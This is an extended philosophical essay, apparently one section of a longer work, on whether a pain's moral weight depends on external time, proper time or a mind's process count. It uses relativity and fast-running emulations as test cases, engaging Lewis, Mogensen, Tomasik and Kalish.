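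Lewis answers that only one of these amounts is an amount of time itself, which he calls external time. He means a single time for the whole world, not the time assigned by a chosen frame. The hour is the traveller's personal time. This is roughly the time on the traveller's wristwatch, but Lewis does not want to make watches infallible by definition. A badly regulated watch worn by someone who stays at home measures neither external nor personal time.

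Lewis therefore defines personal time by the part it plays in a life. An ordinary person's life follows a regular pattern in external time: memories accumulate, food digests, hair grows, and the hands of the watch go round. The stages of a time traveller's life do not fit this pattern when we date them by external time. Apart from the choice of a zero point, only one way of redating them makes them fit, and those dates are the traveller's personal time. He compares the result to a mountain railway, on which a place two miles due east may be nine miles down the line. Distance along the track is definite without being an extra dimension of space.

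The same method works for a fast emulation. If an upload running a thousand times faster than an ordinary person has a simulated body, then in an hour it forms as many memories, digests as many simulated meals and grows as much simulated hair as an ordinary person does in a thousand hours. If we date these events so that they follow the ordinary pattern, that hour counts as a thousand hours. Measuring a life by its own processes is therefore coherent, and it doesn't require an inner sense of time passing.

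Lewis writes that personal time "isn't really time" but plays the role in the traveller's life that time plays in other lives. A supporter of the process-count view can accept this, because that view is about which measure of a pain's length matters, not about the nature of time. But Lewis's definition leaves open whether playing that role is enough to make a pain worse when it lasts longer in personal time.

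It is also unclear which processes set the dates when they are out of sync. *Personal Time and Transmigration Time Travel* (2024) points out that coffee and stress disturb the body's clock. One repair defines personal time as what a good wristwatch, or a caesium clock, would show if it were with the person throughout. Another, designed for stories in which only a mind travels, uses mental regularities alone. People form few new memories during sleep, though their personal time should continue, so this version has to draw on other mental activity in the sleeping brain. For an ordinary person the two repairs give nearly the same answer. For the thousandfold upload, a caesium clock next to the computer shows one hour, while the mental regularities give a thousand.

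Lewis was unsure whether the personal time of someone who is frozen and later revived departs from external time at all. In a letter quoted in Wasserman's (2026) *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, a fiftieth-anniversary review of Lewis's paper, his reason is that freezing slows different processes to different degrees and leaves the rates of fundamental atomic processes unchanged. The same doubt applies to an emulation, because speeding up a program does not speed up the atomic processes in the hardware.

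Relativity does not establish that experienced time depends on a mind's own processes. Wasserman observes that the theory, on its standard interpretation, has no single external time that could differ from a traveller's personal time, and that the twin case compares the proper times of two people. Marques (2026), in *Is it Time Travel?*, adds that personal time would match the traveller's proper time in any relativistic scenario. If so, the travelling twin is not an example of someone whose own processes run at a different rate from a clock carried on the journey.

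### Other measures that every frame agrees on

The argument fails at premise 7, which says that no other plausible measure is frame-independent. Mogensen considers the related idea that special relativity leaves pains with no objective duration at all. Proper time is a counterexample to both claims, because it is also the same in every frame. By that measure the patient's headache is longer, at 80 minutes to the emulation's 60. One commenter on *Utilitarianism and relativity realism* had suggested adding up happiness over the proper time along each person's worldline.

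Frame-independence is also a weak test, because a count can pass it without measuring experienced time. The number of heartbeats during a headache is the same for all observers, but a racing heart does not make the headache longer. The number of processor cycles an emulation uses is also frame-independent. If engineers move the emulation to a chip that needs twice as many cycles for each operation, the count doubles, but the emulation's experience presumably stays the same.

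The same difficulty applies to Tomasik's question about animals. In 2013 Tomasik added theoretical estimates of how often neurons fire, which the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski had derived from the brain's glucose use. The estimated average was 6.18 times a second in mice and 1.68 in humans. If each firing of an average neuron counted as a step, an hour of pain would be about 3.7 times as long for a mouse as for a person. Tomasik was not sure that the firing rate is a good proxy for the rate of experience, and that doubt remains even though all observers would count the same firings.

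A supporter who rejects external time still needs a reason, independent of reference frames, to count a mind's own steps instead. Pablo Stafforini gave one in the same Felicifia thread in March 2012. He wrote that, for a utilitarian who cares about pleasure and pain, only the computation matters, not its speed, and that a faster run would fit the same amount of pain into less time. Tomasik agreed that if a happiness algorithm takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however quickly they run. A commenter on Mogensen's paper later applied the point to brains, arguing that if two identical brains go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other, any plausible theory should give their experiences equal value.

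This reasoning would be no stronger or weaker in Newton's universe, where everyone agrees on external time. *The subject in subjective time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the two issues separately. It argues for subjective time from thought experiments in which all of a mind's functions speed up or slow down together, and defends objective time against the claim that relativity undermines it.

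## The case that proper time is the objective length of an experience

Anyone who measures pains in clock time has to say which clock counts. In the first endnote to *Welfare and Felt Duration*, which he drafted with help from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Mogensen says we can take a pain's objective duration to be the proper time it fills on the sufferer's worldline. This is the time an ideal clock travelling with the sufferer would record. In special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about how much time separates a pain's beginning from its end, but they all agree on what that clock would record, so the pain can still have an objective duration.

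### One pain, many external times

In the 2023 working paper that became the article, Mogensen uses "objective duration" to mean the length of the sufferer's worldline from the start of a pain to its end. He concedes that a pain has no objective duration in the sense of a single figure that all observers would measure on their own clocks.

This definition also covers a sufferer who changes speed. Suppose the travelling twin has a migraine that, by the ship's clock, starts an hour before the ship turns for home and stops an hour after. The twin is not at rest in any single inertial frame for the whole migraine. It lasts three hours and twenty minutes in the Earth's frame, and about five hours and thirty-three minutes in the ship's outbound rest frame. Its proper time is two hours, one on each leg, and observers in either frame can calculate this from their own figures.

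So a pain can have an objective length in a relativistic world. This doesn't show that a longer pain is worse because of that length. Mogensen says in the working paper that he offers no positive argument for that view, though he thinks it "a lot more plausible than it might initially appear". He also gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself, and that a pain's length is normally a sign of some deeper property that makes it bad.

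### The trouble with felt duration

Mogensen's main target is felt duration, and he examines two theories of what it is. On the first, time seems to slow down when people notice that outside events are moving slowly compared with their own thoughts. This fits reports from accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds the theory plausible for such cases but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts and memories move faster than usual relative to the outside world.

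That objection is weaker against the process-count view, because the steps being counted can be much smaller than whole thoughts. In a fast emulation everything speeds up, including whatever processes produce the pain. Devin Kalish makes a related complaint in *The subject in subjective time*, suggesting that when people imagine thinking faster, they picture an ordinary racing mind rather than the deeper change that would make the whole world appear in slow motion.

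The second theory divides experience into frames, like a film, and takes felt duration to be the number of frames. This is a kind of process count in which each frame is a step. Mogensen objects that a mind could have continuous experience with no division into frames. Its pains would then contain no definite number of frames, uncountably many, or just one. If each pain contained just one, eight hours of unbroken pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second of it.

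Frames might matter for a different reason. Suppose experience consists of brief moments of awareness separated by gaps too short to notice, and a faster frame rate shortens the gaps but not the moments. A fast mind would then be in pain for more of each hour. If a moment of pain lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, closing the gaps completely multiplies the time in pain by 1 + y/x. With moments of 20 milliseconds and gaps of 30, no increase in speed could make an hour of pain more than two and a half times as bad. The factor could reach a million only if conscious moments filled just a millionth of ordinary waking life.

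Mogensen regards the flicker as conjecture. He also points out that on this account pain is still measured by its objective duration, since the fast mind is worse off only because pain fills more of its clock time. A defender of proper time can therefore accept that some fast minds suffer more per hour than slow ones, up to a limit.

Mogensen admits that he hasn't ruled out a better theory of felt duration, and he challenges his opponents to find one. Even if they fail, that wouldn't show that proper time is the objective length of an experience, because a count of a mind's processes need not be a theory of how long anything feels.

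### Proper time in the philosophy of physics

Philosophers of physics have their own reasons for treating proper time as the time that passes for an object. *Special Relativity and the Lapse of Time* gives a broader version of Mogensen's reply. It argues that people who use relativity to deny that time objectively elapses have overlooked proper time, which tracks that lapse and is the same for every observer.

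Dennis Dieks, who gives each worldline its own "now", also treats proper time as central. His *Special relativity and the flow of time* (1988) replies to the philosopher Nicholas Maxwell, who had argued that special relativity conflicts with the idea of one past and many possible futures. In a passage that Bacelar Valente quotes, Dieks writes that only proper time has an absolute meaning as an "ordering parameter" for physical processes. His *Becoming, relativity and locality* (2005) adds that events come into being simply by happening at their own places in spacetime. If a pain is a process in a body, it too unfolds along a worldline, and distant clocks are irrelevant to it.

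However, an ordering parameter need not measure the length of the intervals between events. Lachièze-Rey notes that a quantity can increase all the way along a worldline without equalling proper time. The square of the proper time since a headache began would put the headache's moments in the right order, and so would a running count of the sufferer's mental steps. Dieks's remark favours dating a pain along the sufferer's own worldline over dating it in a frame, but it leaves open how to measure the interval between two dates.

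According to *The arrow of time and the nature of spacetime* (2013), proper time determines the rate at which physical processes happen, because it is the time that appears in the local equations governing them, such as Schrödinger's equation in quantum mechanics. A given chemical reaction takes the same amount of proper time whenever it starts. If we measured time by the square of proper time instead, the reaction would take longer the later it started, and the laws would have to depend on the date. This is a good reason to treat proper time as the physical length of a process. It would also settle the length of an experience, if an experience is as long as the physical process behind it. A supporter of the process-count view accepts the physics but denies that premise about experience.

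Lachièze-Rey identifies which physical duration belongs to an observer when he describes proper duration as the quantity an observer "may experience and call a duration in the usual sense". His observers include any physical system that can record something, devices as well as people, so a data logger would also experience its proper duration in this sense. Although the word "experience" seems to make proper time the length of an experience, he was not trying to decide whether two minds that run at different speeds on the same desk have equally long experiences in an hour.

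His larger thesis is that nothing in relativity deserves the name "time", because no single quantity does everything that Newton's time did. This does not undermine the proper-time view, which needs only the proper durations of particular histories. A proper duration belongs to a stretch of worldline and does not depend on a date for every event in the universe.

### Simone's life at different speeds

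The case of Simone, whose recorded life is rerun in under an hour or over decades, challenges the last step. Every copy has all of her experiences, and no copy notices the speed. Many people conclude that these lives are equally good in how they feel, which makes proper time look like the wrong measure.

Mogensen reconstructs this reasoning as two claims. The first is that the part of a life's welfare that depends only on how the life feels is the same for Simone and for every copy. The second is that felt duration, which does not vary between runs, best explains this equality. In the 2023 working paper he doubts both claims, the second because the lives might be equally good for a reason unrelated to either kind of duration. In the published article he grants, for the sake of argument, that the second is plausible if the first is, and he attacks the first.

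One argument for equal welfare is that the two lives are subjectively indistinguishable. Because a life extends over time, this has to mean that neither person could ever tell, from her experience at a given moment, that it differs from the other's at the same point. To apply this test, we need a rule for which moments of the two lives count as the same point.

Suppose Simone lived for eighty years and one run replays her life in eight, with an ideal clock started at the beginning of each life. If we pair the moments at which the clocks show the same proper time, the lives are easy to tell apart. When both clocks read four years, Simone is four years old and the copy is having the experiences Simone had at forty. After eight years there is no copy left to compare. If we instead pair the moments by stage of life, Simone's fortieth birthday is paired with the copy's, although one clock reads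 forty years and the other four. The two women then have the same experience at every pair of moments, so their lives are indistinguishable.

Mogensen accepts that the first rule begs the question, because pairing moments by proper time already assumes that proper time is the right basis for comparing the lives. He replies that this "cuts both ways", since pairing them by subjective time assumes the opposite. He also considers requiring only that *some* one-to-one pairing makes the lives indistinguishable. That is too lenient, because it would count one second of unvarying pain as equal to two seconds of the same pain.

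Neither side can use indistinguishability against the other, and this weakens the process-count view more, since Simone's lives were supposed to be evidence for it. But the proper-time view still has an implication that many people will find hard to believe. If Simone spent one of her eighty years in pain, a copy whose life takes an hour is in pain for 45 seconds. On the proper-time view, leaving flicker aside, that is no worse than 45 seconds of equally intense pain in an ordinary person. Mogensen's point about pairing moments gives no reason to accept this.

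A second argument for equal welfare is that every run performs the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, passes through a sequence of configurations with no specified durations. If a mind is a computation of this kind, the speed of the run should make no difference to it. Mogensen replies that this treats a well-known limitation of the model as a discovery about minds. Critics of the computational theory of mind have long objected that it leaves out how thinking unfolds in real time, and the theory's defenders respond by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation.

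The reply is enough to show that time may matter to a mind even if a model of that mind leaves it out. But it does not show that timing affects how bad a pain is. The Turing machine model also leaves out temperature, and few people would conclude from this that a warmer computer suffers more.

### Time "from one's own perspective"

An opponent may object that proper time is itself a kind of subjective time, because it is the time on the sufferer's own clock. As Kalish puts the worry, there is only one correct answer to how long a headache lasts in proper time, but there may also be only one correct answer to how fast a person's experience runs. So having a single correct answer isn't enough to make proper time objective, and it still looks like time "from one's own perspective".

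Kalish answers that the phrase has two senses. Subjective time belongs to a perspective because it depends on how a mind gauges time, whereas proper time belongs to one only because it measures the path the experiencer takes. Proper time doesn't depend on anyone gauging it, and it applies equally to a rock on the travelling twin's ship, which has no perspective.

Kalish's answer seems right, but he rejects the proper-time view. He believes that subjective time is what matters for wellbeing, and that the arguments about mental speed would apply even if special relativity were false. He defends proper time only as a real quantity that can differ from subjective time. But his test for objectivity doesn't favour proper time over a process count, because an engineer can read the number of steps from a machine without asking the emulation how time seems to it.

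### A mind in several places

Kalish also asks where the experiencer whose proper time we should use is located if a mind extends beyond one body, but he leaves the question to others. Proper time belongs to a worldline, and Lachièze-Rey insists that observers can measure it only along their own. An emulation might run on machines on different floors of a building or on different planets, and each machine has its own worldline.

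Strictly speaking, the same problem affects any clock. Physicists usually picture an ideal clock as a point because, as *Indefinite order in the interface of quantum mechanics and gravity* (2023) explains, time then cannot pass differently in different parts of it. The picture also works for larger systems that are compact enough for the differences not to show.

*Proper-time measurement in accelerated relativistic systems* (2019) describes a real clock as having a continuum of proper times, one for each of its parts. If the clock accelerates rigidly in a straight line, the largest difference between these times depends only on its length and its change of speed, not on how quickly it accelerates. For a clock ten metres long that goes from rest to nine-tenths of the speed of light, the difference is about 49 nanoseconds.

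For machines standing on the Earth, the difference comes mainly from height. *Local versus Global Time in Early Relativity Theory* (Dieks, 2024) traces how Einstein arrived at the formula behind the clock comparisons. Near the ground, the formula reduces to gh/c², which is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a height of one metre, so the higher machine gains about 3.4 nanoseconds a year for each metre. If half of an emulation runs in a basement and the other half runs 30 metres above it, the upper half gains about 100 nanoseconds of proper time a year relative to the lower half.

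Stronger gravity increases the effect, but not by much within the solar system. The astronomer Arthur Eddington, whom Dieks quotes, calculated that an atom at the Sun's surface vibrates more slowly than one on Earth by a factor of 1.00000212. A machine that could survive there would fall behind one on Earth by about 67 seconds a year.

High speed can make the difference large. In 1916 Einstein showed that if one clock sits at the centre of a rotating disc and another at the rim, the clock at the rim lags. If the rim moves at four-fifths of the speed of light, its clock records six years while the central clock records ten. No known material could hold together at that speed, but the muons at CERN circled much faster, about seven metres from the centre of their ring. A clock at the centre would have recorded 29 microseconds for each microsecond the muons experienced.

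If half of an emulation is at the centre of the disc and half is at the rim, a headache that lasts 60 minutes by the central clock lasts 36 minutes by the clock at the rim. Unlike the twins, the two halves can exchange signals at a constant distance throughout, so they plausibly support a single mind with a single headache.

One could take an average. *Finite-size clocks in quantum field theory and the twin paradox* (2025) defines the time of an extended ideal clock in this way. Give the part of the clock at position ξ, relative to a central path, a weight F(ξ), and let ℓ(τ, ξ) be the proper time that passes for that part per unit of proper time τ on the central path. If the weights add up to one, the clock's time is

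T = ∫∫ F(ξ) ℓ(τ, ξ) dξ dτ

For a clock under steady acceleration a, ℓ is 1 + a·ξ/c². For a clock standing on the Earth, this again gives the height formula. The definition uses coordinates centred on one path and suits fairly compact clocks, so applying it to the disc is an extrapolation. If the two halves are weighted equally, the headache lasts 48 minutes.

But physics doesn't determine how much each machine counts towards a mind. Weighting the machines by mass seems arbitrary. If nine-tenths of the processing behind the headache happens at the centre, weighting by processing gives 57.6 minutes. This weighting is more sensible, but it makes the length of the pain depend partly on the mind's own processes, which the proper-time view was meant to avoid.

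Another option is a shared time for the whole mind. Dieks explains that local clocks are the natural choice for events in one place, but describing a process that extends from one place to another requires a common time. On the disc, engineers could adjust the rim clocks to show the time of the frame in which the centre is at rest, and the headache would then last 60 minutes everywhere. This shared time is a form of external time, but it is less arbitrary than a passing observer's because the mind's layout determines the frame. However, general relativity doesn't guarantee a common time with such a direct physical meaning, since that depends on symmetries that spacetime may lack.

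A defender of proper time could instead accept that the headache has only a range of lengths, from 36 to 60 minutes. On the disc that would be a real problem, because a doctor could not say whether this headache was longer than an ordinary one of 50 minutes. It would not matter on Earth, where the range for an hour's headache in the emulation spread over 30 metres of height is about twelve trillionths of a second, a small fraction of one cycle of a modern processor. The process-count view avoids this range, but its defenders have to choose between counting every step on both machines and counting only the longest chain of dependent steps. If the machines share the work equally and in parallel, those counts differ by a factor of two, even when the machines sit side by side on one shelf.

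## The case that relativity leaves the question open

Brian Tomasik and Devin Kalish both want to measure a pain by the sufferer's subjective time, meaning something close to a process count. Neither thinks relativity supports the idea, and each defends it on other grounds. Tomasik told DanielLC on Felicifia in 2011 that the comparison between an AI and a human was "orthogonal to special relativity". Kalish says in his master's thesis, *The subject in subjective time*, that his arguments would hold even if special relativity were false.

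### What a brain can do in the time

Tomasik pointed out that DanielLC's puzzle about reference frames doesn't need an AI. One could also ask whether a human matters less when they move so fast that they run slowly in another human's frame. Tomasik answered that only subjective time matters, because time is relevant only for what a brain can do in it. That reason applies equally to people on ships and to two computers on one desk.

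A later essay, Tomasik's *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?*, gives the reasoning in more detail. It starts from the idea that experience consists of operations running in a brain, rather than static features that a brain has over a stretch of physical time. If so, the pace of experience depends on the speed of those operations, not on physical time. One minute of toothache in a brain running at double speed would then be indistinguishable, as an experience, from two minutes of the same toothache in a normal-speed brain.

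Like Mogensen, Tomasik sets aside mere beliefs about duration. If an agent were programmed to believe it had lived through trillions of years, he would not give it the moral weight of a mind that really had.

The argument depends on its first step. A defender of proper time can agree that operations in the brain produce the toothache, but hold that the toothache is a state that lasts for as many minutes as the sufferer is in it. Tomasik leaves some room for this view. He thinks a person could care about physical time as well as mental time, and might count a mind running at ten times the speed as only eight times as important.

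### Slow-motion spells and arcade games

Kalish adds that his arguments would also hold for two beings who share a reference frame. An earlier outline of the thesis, *draft amnesty week response to mogenson on subjective time*, notes that two beings can share almost the same frame yet differ radically in subjective time.

In his first argument, Kalish imagines a warlock whose spell slows every process in a listener's brain and body to a tenth of its usual speed. A friend spreads one minute of talk over ten minutes so that the listener can follow. If the listener's experience kept its old pace, the listener would experience the end of the conversation after one minute, nine minutes before the friend got to it. Kalish compares this mismatch to jet lag and thinks it absurd. He concludes that experience runs at the same pace as the mental functions that respond to the world and act on it.

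That conclusion is close to the premise assumed in the travelling twin case, but Kalish reaches it without relativity, by considering a conversation on Earth.

The spell shows at most that the same experience can fill different amounts of clock time. To argue that subjective time is what matters, Kalish borrows an arcade game called Roy from the animated series *Rick and Morty*. A player wakes up when the headset comes off and learns that the whole life they remember took a few minutes. Kalish compares this fast game with two others that last just as long by the clock. In an ordinary game, the player's brain runs at its usual speed and the player feels, on average, as good or bad as in the fast game. In a memory game, the player receives false memories of decades and wakes up believing them.

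The fast game contains no more wellbeing than either of the others when measured by clock time, and waking up from it feels the same as waking up from the memory game. Yet the fast game seems to matter far more to the player's life. Kalish cannot give up this intuition, which he feels most strongly about suffering. He would not trade one ordinary second of agony for half a second of the same agony that felt like a million years.

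He admits that the intuition needs an explanation, and offers one tentatively. Wellbeing matters because it is good or bad *for* someone, so perhaps we should add it up over the subject instead of over time. Let E(t) be how well or badly off the subject is at time t, and let T(t) be how far the subject's stream of thought has advanced by then. The total is

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

where T′ is the rate at which the stream advances. For example, a pain of constant intensity 5 that lasts an hour comes to 5 units in an ordinary mind and 50 in a mind that runs ten times as fast. If t is proper time, T′ is the process rate and E stays at 1, the integral is simply the process count.

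Kalish supports this by comparing experience to the processing of hormones. A slowed brain processes the same number of hormone molecules over a longer time. Nobody would say that it had processed more hormone because each molecule took longer, so he asks why we should measure experience differently. One answer is that a pain may be a state, like being ill, rather than a quantity that passes through the brain. Kalish raises a related doubt himself, that two seconds of an unchanging pain still seem worse than one, although no thought advances during either.

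### Two factors in one formula

The formula for the process count, N = ∫ r dτ, shows why Tomasik and Kalish can set relativity aside. Writing out dτ in terms of speed gives

N = ∫ r √(1 − v²/c²) dt

The square root depends on how the mind travels, and r depends on how fast its program runs. The two questions are independent in the sense that engineers can change either factor without changing the other.

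If r is constant, it comes outside the integral and N = rτ. For two minds that have the same process rate but make different journeys,

N₁/N₂ = τ₁/τ₂

If the twins' brains run at the same average rate per unit of proper time, the rate cancels, and their process counts are in the same ratio as their clock readings, six to ten. On any voyage, process count stays proportional to proper time as long as the traveller's brain works at its normal rate.

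For two minds that make the same journey at different process rates, τ is the same and

N₁/N₂ = r₁/r₂

This ratio no longer contains the speed v or the speed of light c, so it would be the same in Newton's universe, as Kalish's claim requires.

Four copies of one emulation show both effects. Two stay on Earth and two go on the ten-year round trip at four-fifths of the speed of light. In each pair, one copy runs at the speed of the original brain and the other runs a thousand times faster. The last column gives each copy's process count in years of normal-speed life.

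| Emulation | External time (Earth's frame) | Proper time | Process count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, at home | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years' worth |
| Normal speed, aboard | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years' worth |
| Thousandfold speed, at home | 10 years | 10 years | 10,000 years' worth |
| Thousandfold speed, aboard | 10 years | 6 years | 6,000 years' worth |

Travel reduces both the copy's proper time and its process count by 40 percent, whatever speed the program runs at. Running the program a thousand times faster multiplies the process count by a thousand but doesn't change proper time, whether or not the copy travels. Time dilation therefore fits both the view that experienced time follows proper time and the view that it follows the process count. The two views disagree about the speed-up, which involves no time dilation.

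Relativity rules out only one measure, external time, because, as DanielLC argued, it depends on the frame. In the ship's outbound rest frame, the trip takes 16 years and 8 months instead of ten years. Using that frame would change every entry in the external-time column to this figure and leave the other two columns the same.

Many other measures also survive. Suppose the length of an experience is

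L = ∫ g(r) dτ

where g(r) is the weight of each second of proper time at process rate r, and the normal human rate is 1. Setting g(r) = r gives the process-count view, and setting g(r) = 1 gives the proper-time view. Tomasik's compromise requires that g(10) = 8. One rule that fits it gives seven-ninths of the weight to process count and two-ninths to proper time. Under that rule, the thousandfold emulation lives 7,780 years at home and 4,668 aboard.

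Whatever g is, a copy aboard gets six-tenths of what it would get at home, and observers in every frame agree on both amounts. Relativity determines how much proper time each journey contains, but not how to weight that time.

Running a copy faster can also offset the effect of travel. If engineers run the copy on the ship at five-thirds of normal speed, it goes through ten years' worth of steps in six years of proper time and comes home remembering as long a life as the normal-speed copy on Earth. The two have lived equally long on the process-count view, but the one on the ship has lived four years less on the proper-time view. Supporters of the two views would agree about every clock reading and every step.

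### Relativity as a precedent

Someone who accepts all this might still appeal to relativity as a precedent. People were once certain that everyone shared a single time, and they were wrong. They may also be wrong to think that an hour contains the same amount of experienced time for every mind in a room.

The precedent removes one objection to the process-count view, which is that two experiences that begin together and end together must last equally long. The twin case shows that this is false in general, but it remains true of processes that share a worldline. A fast emulation and the engineer sitting next to it have very nearly the same worldline, so a critic can limit the objection to processes on a single worldline and still apply it to the emulation and the engineer.

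Showing that an old belief was wrong also doesn't settle what should replace it. In *The Maze of Moral Relativism*, the philosopher Boghossian (2011) compares witches with absolute simultaneity. When people stopped believing in witches, they dropped the idea altogether rather than speaking of people who are witches relative to a belief system. When Einstein rejected absolute simultaneity, physicists kept simultaneity relative to a frame, because it plays much the same role in physics. Whether a rejected absolute should be replaced therefore depends on whether anything else can play its role.

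Newton's time was both the measure of how long physical processes take and the natural candidate for what makes a longer pain worse. Proper time has replaced it as the physical measure. Proper time and process count are both candidates for what makes a longer pain worse, and the physicists who replaced Newton's time had no need to choose between them.

The process-count view also differs in structure from relative simultaneity, although the phrase "time relative to a mind" makes them sound similar. Boghossian writes in *Three Kinds of Relativism* that Einstein found that simultaneity involves an extra term, the frame of reference. Once we decide what counts as a step, a process count has no such term, because every observer counts the same steps.

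Philosophers have used relativity as a model before. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman argues that an act is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, just as two distant events are simultaneous only in relation to an inertial frame. Boghossian accepts the physics but rejects the comparison. He argues that saying slavery is wrong relative to a moral code describes what the code implies. Defenders and opponents of slavery could both agree with that statement, so it cannot replace the judgement that slavery is wrong.

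The physics of simultaneity can't settle this dispute, and Harman doesn't rely on it alone. He connects morality with reasons for action, and asks his students to imagine invulnerable Martians who have no reason to spare human beings. Some students conclude that it would not be wrong for the Martians to harm people. The analogy with simultaneity helps explain what moral relativism is, but the case for it has to come from arguments like this one.

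Bacciagaluppi (2007), in *Is logic empirical?*, discusses a second example, a 1968 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. General relativity had led physicists to revise their geometry, and Putnam argued by analogy that quantum mechanics should lead us to revise our logic. He also claimed that the new logic would resolve all the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. Most of the later debate was about that claim, and the verdict was that Putnam was mistaken. The precedent from geometry made a revision of logic easier to take seriously, but it could not show that the new logic would resolve the paradoxes.

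One could instead treat the precedent as evidence that our confident beliefs about time are unreliable. If one has failed before, we should be less confident in the ones we hold now. But this applies to beliefs on both sides, including the conviction that a life in the arcade game is worth decades, and a single failure is only weak evidence about the rest.

### Does the burden of proof shift?

The precedent can feel like support for the process-count view because it rules out a rival. Suppose someone who has never heard of relativity thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that external time is the right measure of a pain, a 30 per cent chance that process count is and a 20 per cent chance that proper time is. After learning about the twins, this person rules out external time and scales up the other two in proportion, to 60 and 40 per cent. Confidence in both has doubled, so the odds between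 process count and proper time are still three to two.

Even this result overstates the support for process count. In Newton's physics, external time and proper time always agree, so hardly anyone who measured pains by the clock would have distinguished them. Such a person would probably switch to proper time, the time on the sufferer's own clock, on learning that the two can differ. If all the confidence in external time moves to proper time, confidence in process count stays at 30 per cent.

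A supporter of the process-count view can reply that the precedent still shifts the burden of proof. Before Einstein, people assumed that a single clock could measure every life, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Now that this assumption has failed, defenders of clock time must argue for their view too. The reply has some force against Mogensen, whose working paper gave no positive argument for objective duration but called it "the natural alternative" to felt duration. If objective duration seems natural only because people used to believe in one time for everyone, its seeming natural is a poor reason to accept it.

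But proper time never depended on there being one time for everyone, so the failure of that belief doesn't count against it. Defenders of proper time can also point out that an hour's headache is worse than a five-minute one, but this doesn't favour their view over the other, because human brains all run at roughly the same rate. When r hardly varies, N = rτ means that steps and minutes rise together, so an everyday judgement about pain that fits one measure also fits the other.

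Mogensen ends the published article by saying that his criticisms of felt duration, which have nothing to do with relativity, shift the burden of proof onto those who think that how long a life feels is what matters. Kalish accepts that challenge and tries to meet it by appealing to the subject's stream of thought, also without relying on relativity.

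## How a faster program differs from a fast traveller

The travelling twin comes home having lived through less time than everyone else, so the traveller matches a slow program, and a fast emulation is more like the twin who stayed at home. For one person to live a thousand years while the rest of humanity lives eight and a half hours, everyone else would have to fly away and back at a speed within about five parts in ten trillion of the speed of light. Bostrom and Yudkowsky get the same ratio by running one brain's program a million times faster. They think this should be physically possible because the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light.

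Matching the program with the right twin corrects the direction of the comparison, but other differences remain. Travellers and engineers could detect most of them with clocks and telescopes, without first agreeing on what makes an experience long.

### The clock in the same room

Seen from Earth, a ship's motion slows everything on board in the same proportion, including the engines, the watches and the passengers' thoughts. The ratio between the speeds of any two processes on board is therefore the same as on the ground. For example, half of any sample of the radioactive isotope fluorine-18 decays in 110 minutes. On a ship travelling at four-fifths of the speed of light, this still takes 110 minutes by the ship's clock, and a passenger does 110 minutes' worth of thinking in that time. If the sample is instead next to a computer running an emulation a thousand times faster than a human brain,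 half of it still decays in 110 minutes by the clock, but the emulation does about 76 days' worth of thinking in that time.

We can tell a faster program from a fast traveller by counting how many steps the mind takes per tick of an ideal clock beside it. Speeding up the program increases that rate, while a journey leaves it unchanged.

An engineer can also make one program run a thousand times faster without changing the speed of a program on the next computer. Time dilation isn't selective in this way. It depends on the path travelled, so two passengers in adjacent seats on a ship go through the same amount of proper time because they share a path.

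*The subject in subjective time* credits Brian McNiff with the worry that the process that gives us our sense of time might be one that nobody can slow down or speed up. For the traveller, the principle of relativity rules this out, provided the process is physical. For the emulation, Kalish has to argue case by case. When someone holds a conversation at a tenth of the usual speed, it is hard to identify any part of the mind that has kept its old pace. The likeliest physical obstacles, such as the speed of light, limit how fast a mind can run but not how slowly. Kalish adds that a turtle pushing a toy around looks as if it is playing when the film is sped up, so some animals may already live at a slower pace than ours. It would also be a strange coincidence if humans were the fastest minds possible. These arguments make variable speed plausible, but they don't guarantee, as relativity does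 for the traveller, that everything an experience depends on changes by the same factor.

### Who is the slow one?

When two ships pass each other at a relative speed of four-fifths the speed of light, each crew calculates that the other's clocks are running at 0.6 of the normal rate. By contrast, if one emulation runs at normal speed and another beside it runs a thousand times faster, both find that the second is faster by a factor of a thousand.

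The fast program runs at 1,000 times the speed of the slow one, and the slow one runs at 1/1,000 the speed of the fast one. These ratios multiply to 1, so the programs agree about which of them is faster and by how much. The ships' ratios multiply to 0.36 because each crew finds the other's clock running at 0.6 times the rate of its own. Both crews can be right because they disagree about which events are simultaneous, a disagreement that doesn't arise for programs on the same desk.

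While the traveller coasts in either direction, each twin calculates that the other is ageing more slowly. When they meet, they can compare clocks and agree on which of them has aged less. The two programs have no stage at which each would calculate that the other is running more slowly.

Gravitational time dilation is a closer match. Physicists in Braunschweig and Garching agree that the clock in Garching runs faster, and they would still agree if each laboratory measured the other's signals separately. Observers at the centre and rim of the steadily rotating disc also agree that the clock at the rim runs slower. Time dilation is symmetric between the ships because they move at constant velocity, but it is not symmetric in general.

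A larger effect would need an extreme object. Inside a hollow, perfectly round shell, the shell's gravitational pull cancels out, so a person would float weightless, but clocks there still run slower than clocks far away. They would run at half speed if the shell had a radius of ten kilometres and about two and a half times the mass of the Sun, though no known material could support such a shell. The person inside would see distant events at double speed, steadily and in every direction, and a distant observer would see the person at half speed. A half-speed emulation would see the outside world in much the same way as the person in the shell, and the engineers watching it would see much the same as the distant observer.

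Even the shell fails the clock test, because any watch the person takes inside slows down too, so the person's processes still run at the ordinary human rate per tick. Gravity reproduces the agreement between a fast program and a slow one about which is faster, but it cannot make a mind run faster relative to a watch beside it.

### Travel can only take time away

Norton's geometrical point, that the straight worldline between two events has the greatest proper time, follows directly from the formula for proper time. Suppose the twins part and meet again after a time T in the home twin's rest frame. The traveller's proper time is the sum of the short stretches of that time, each multiplied by √(1 − v²/c²). This factor is 1 when v is zero and less than 1 otherwise, so the total is less than T for any traveller who moves, whatever the route or engine.

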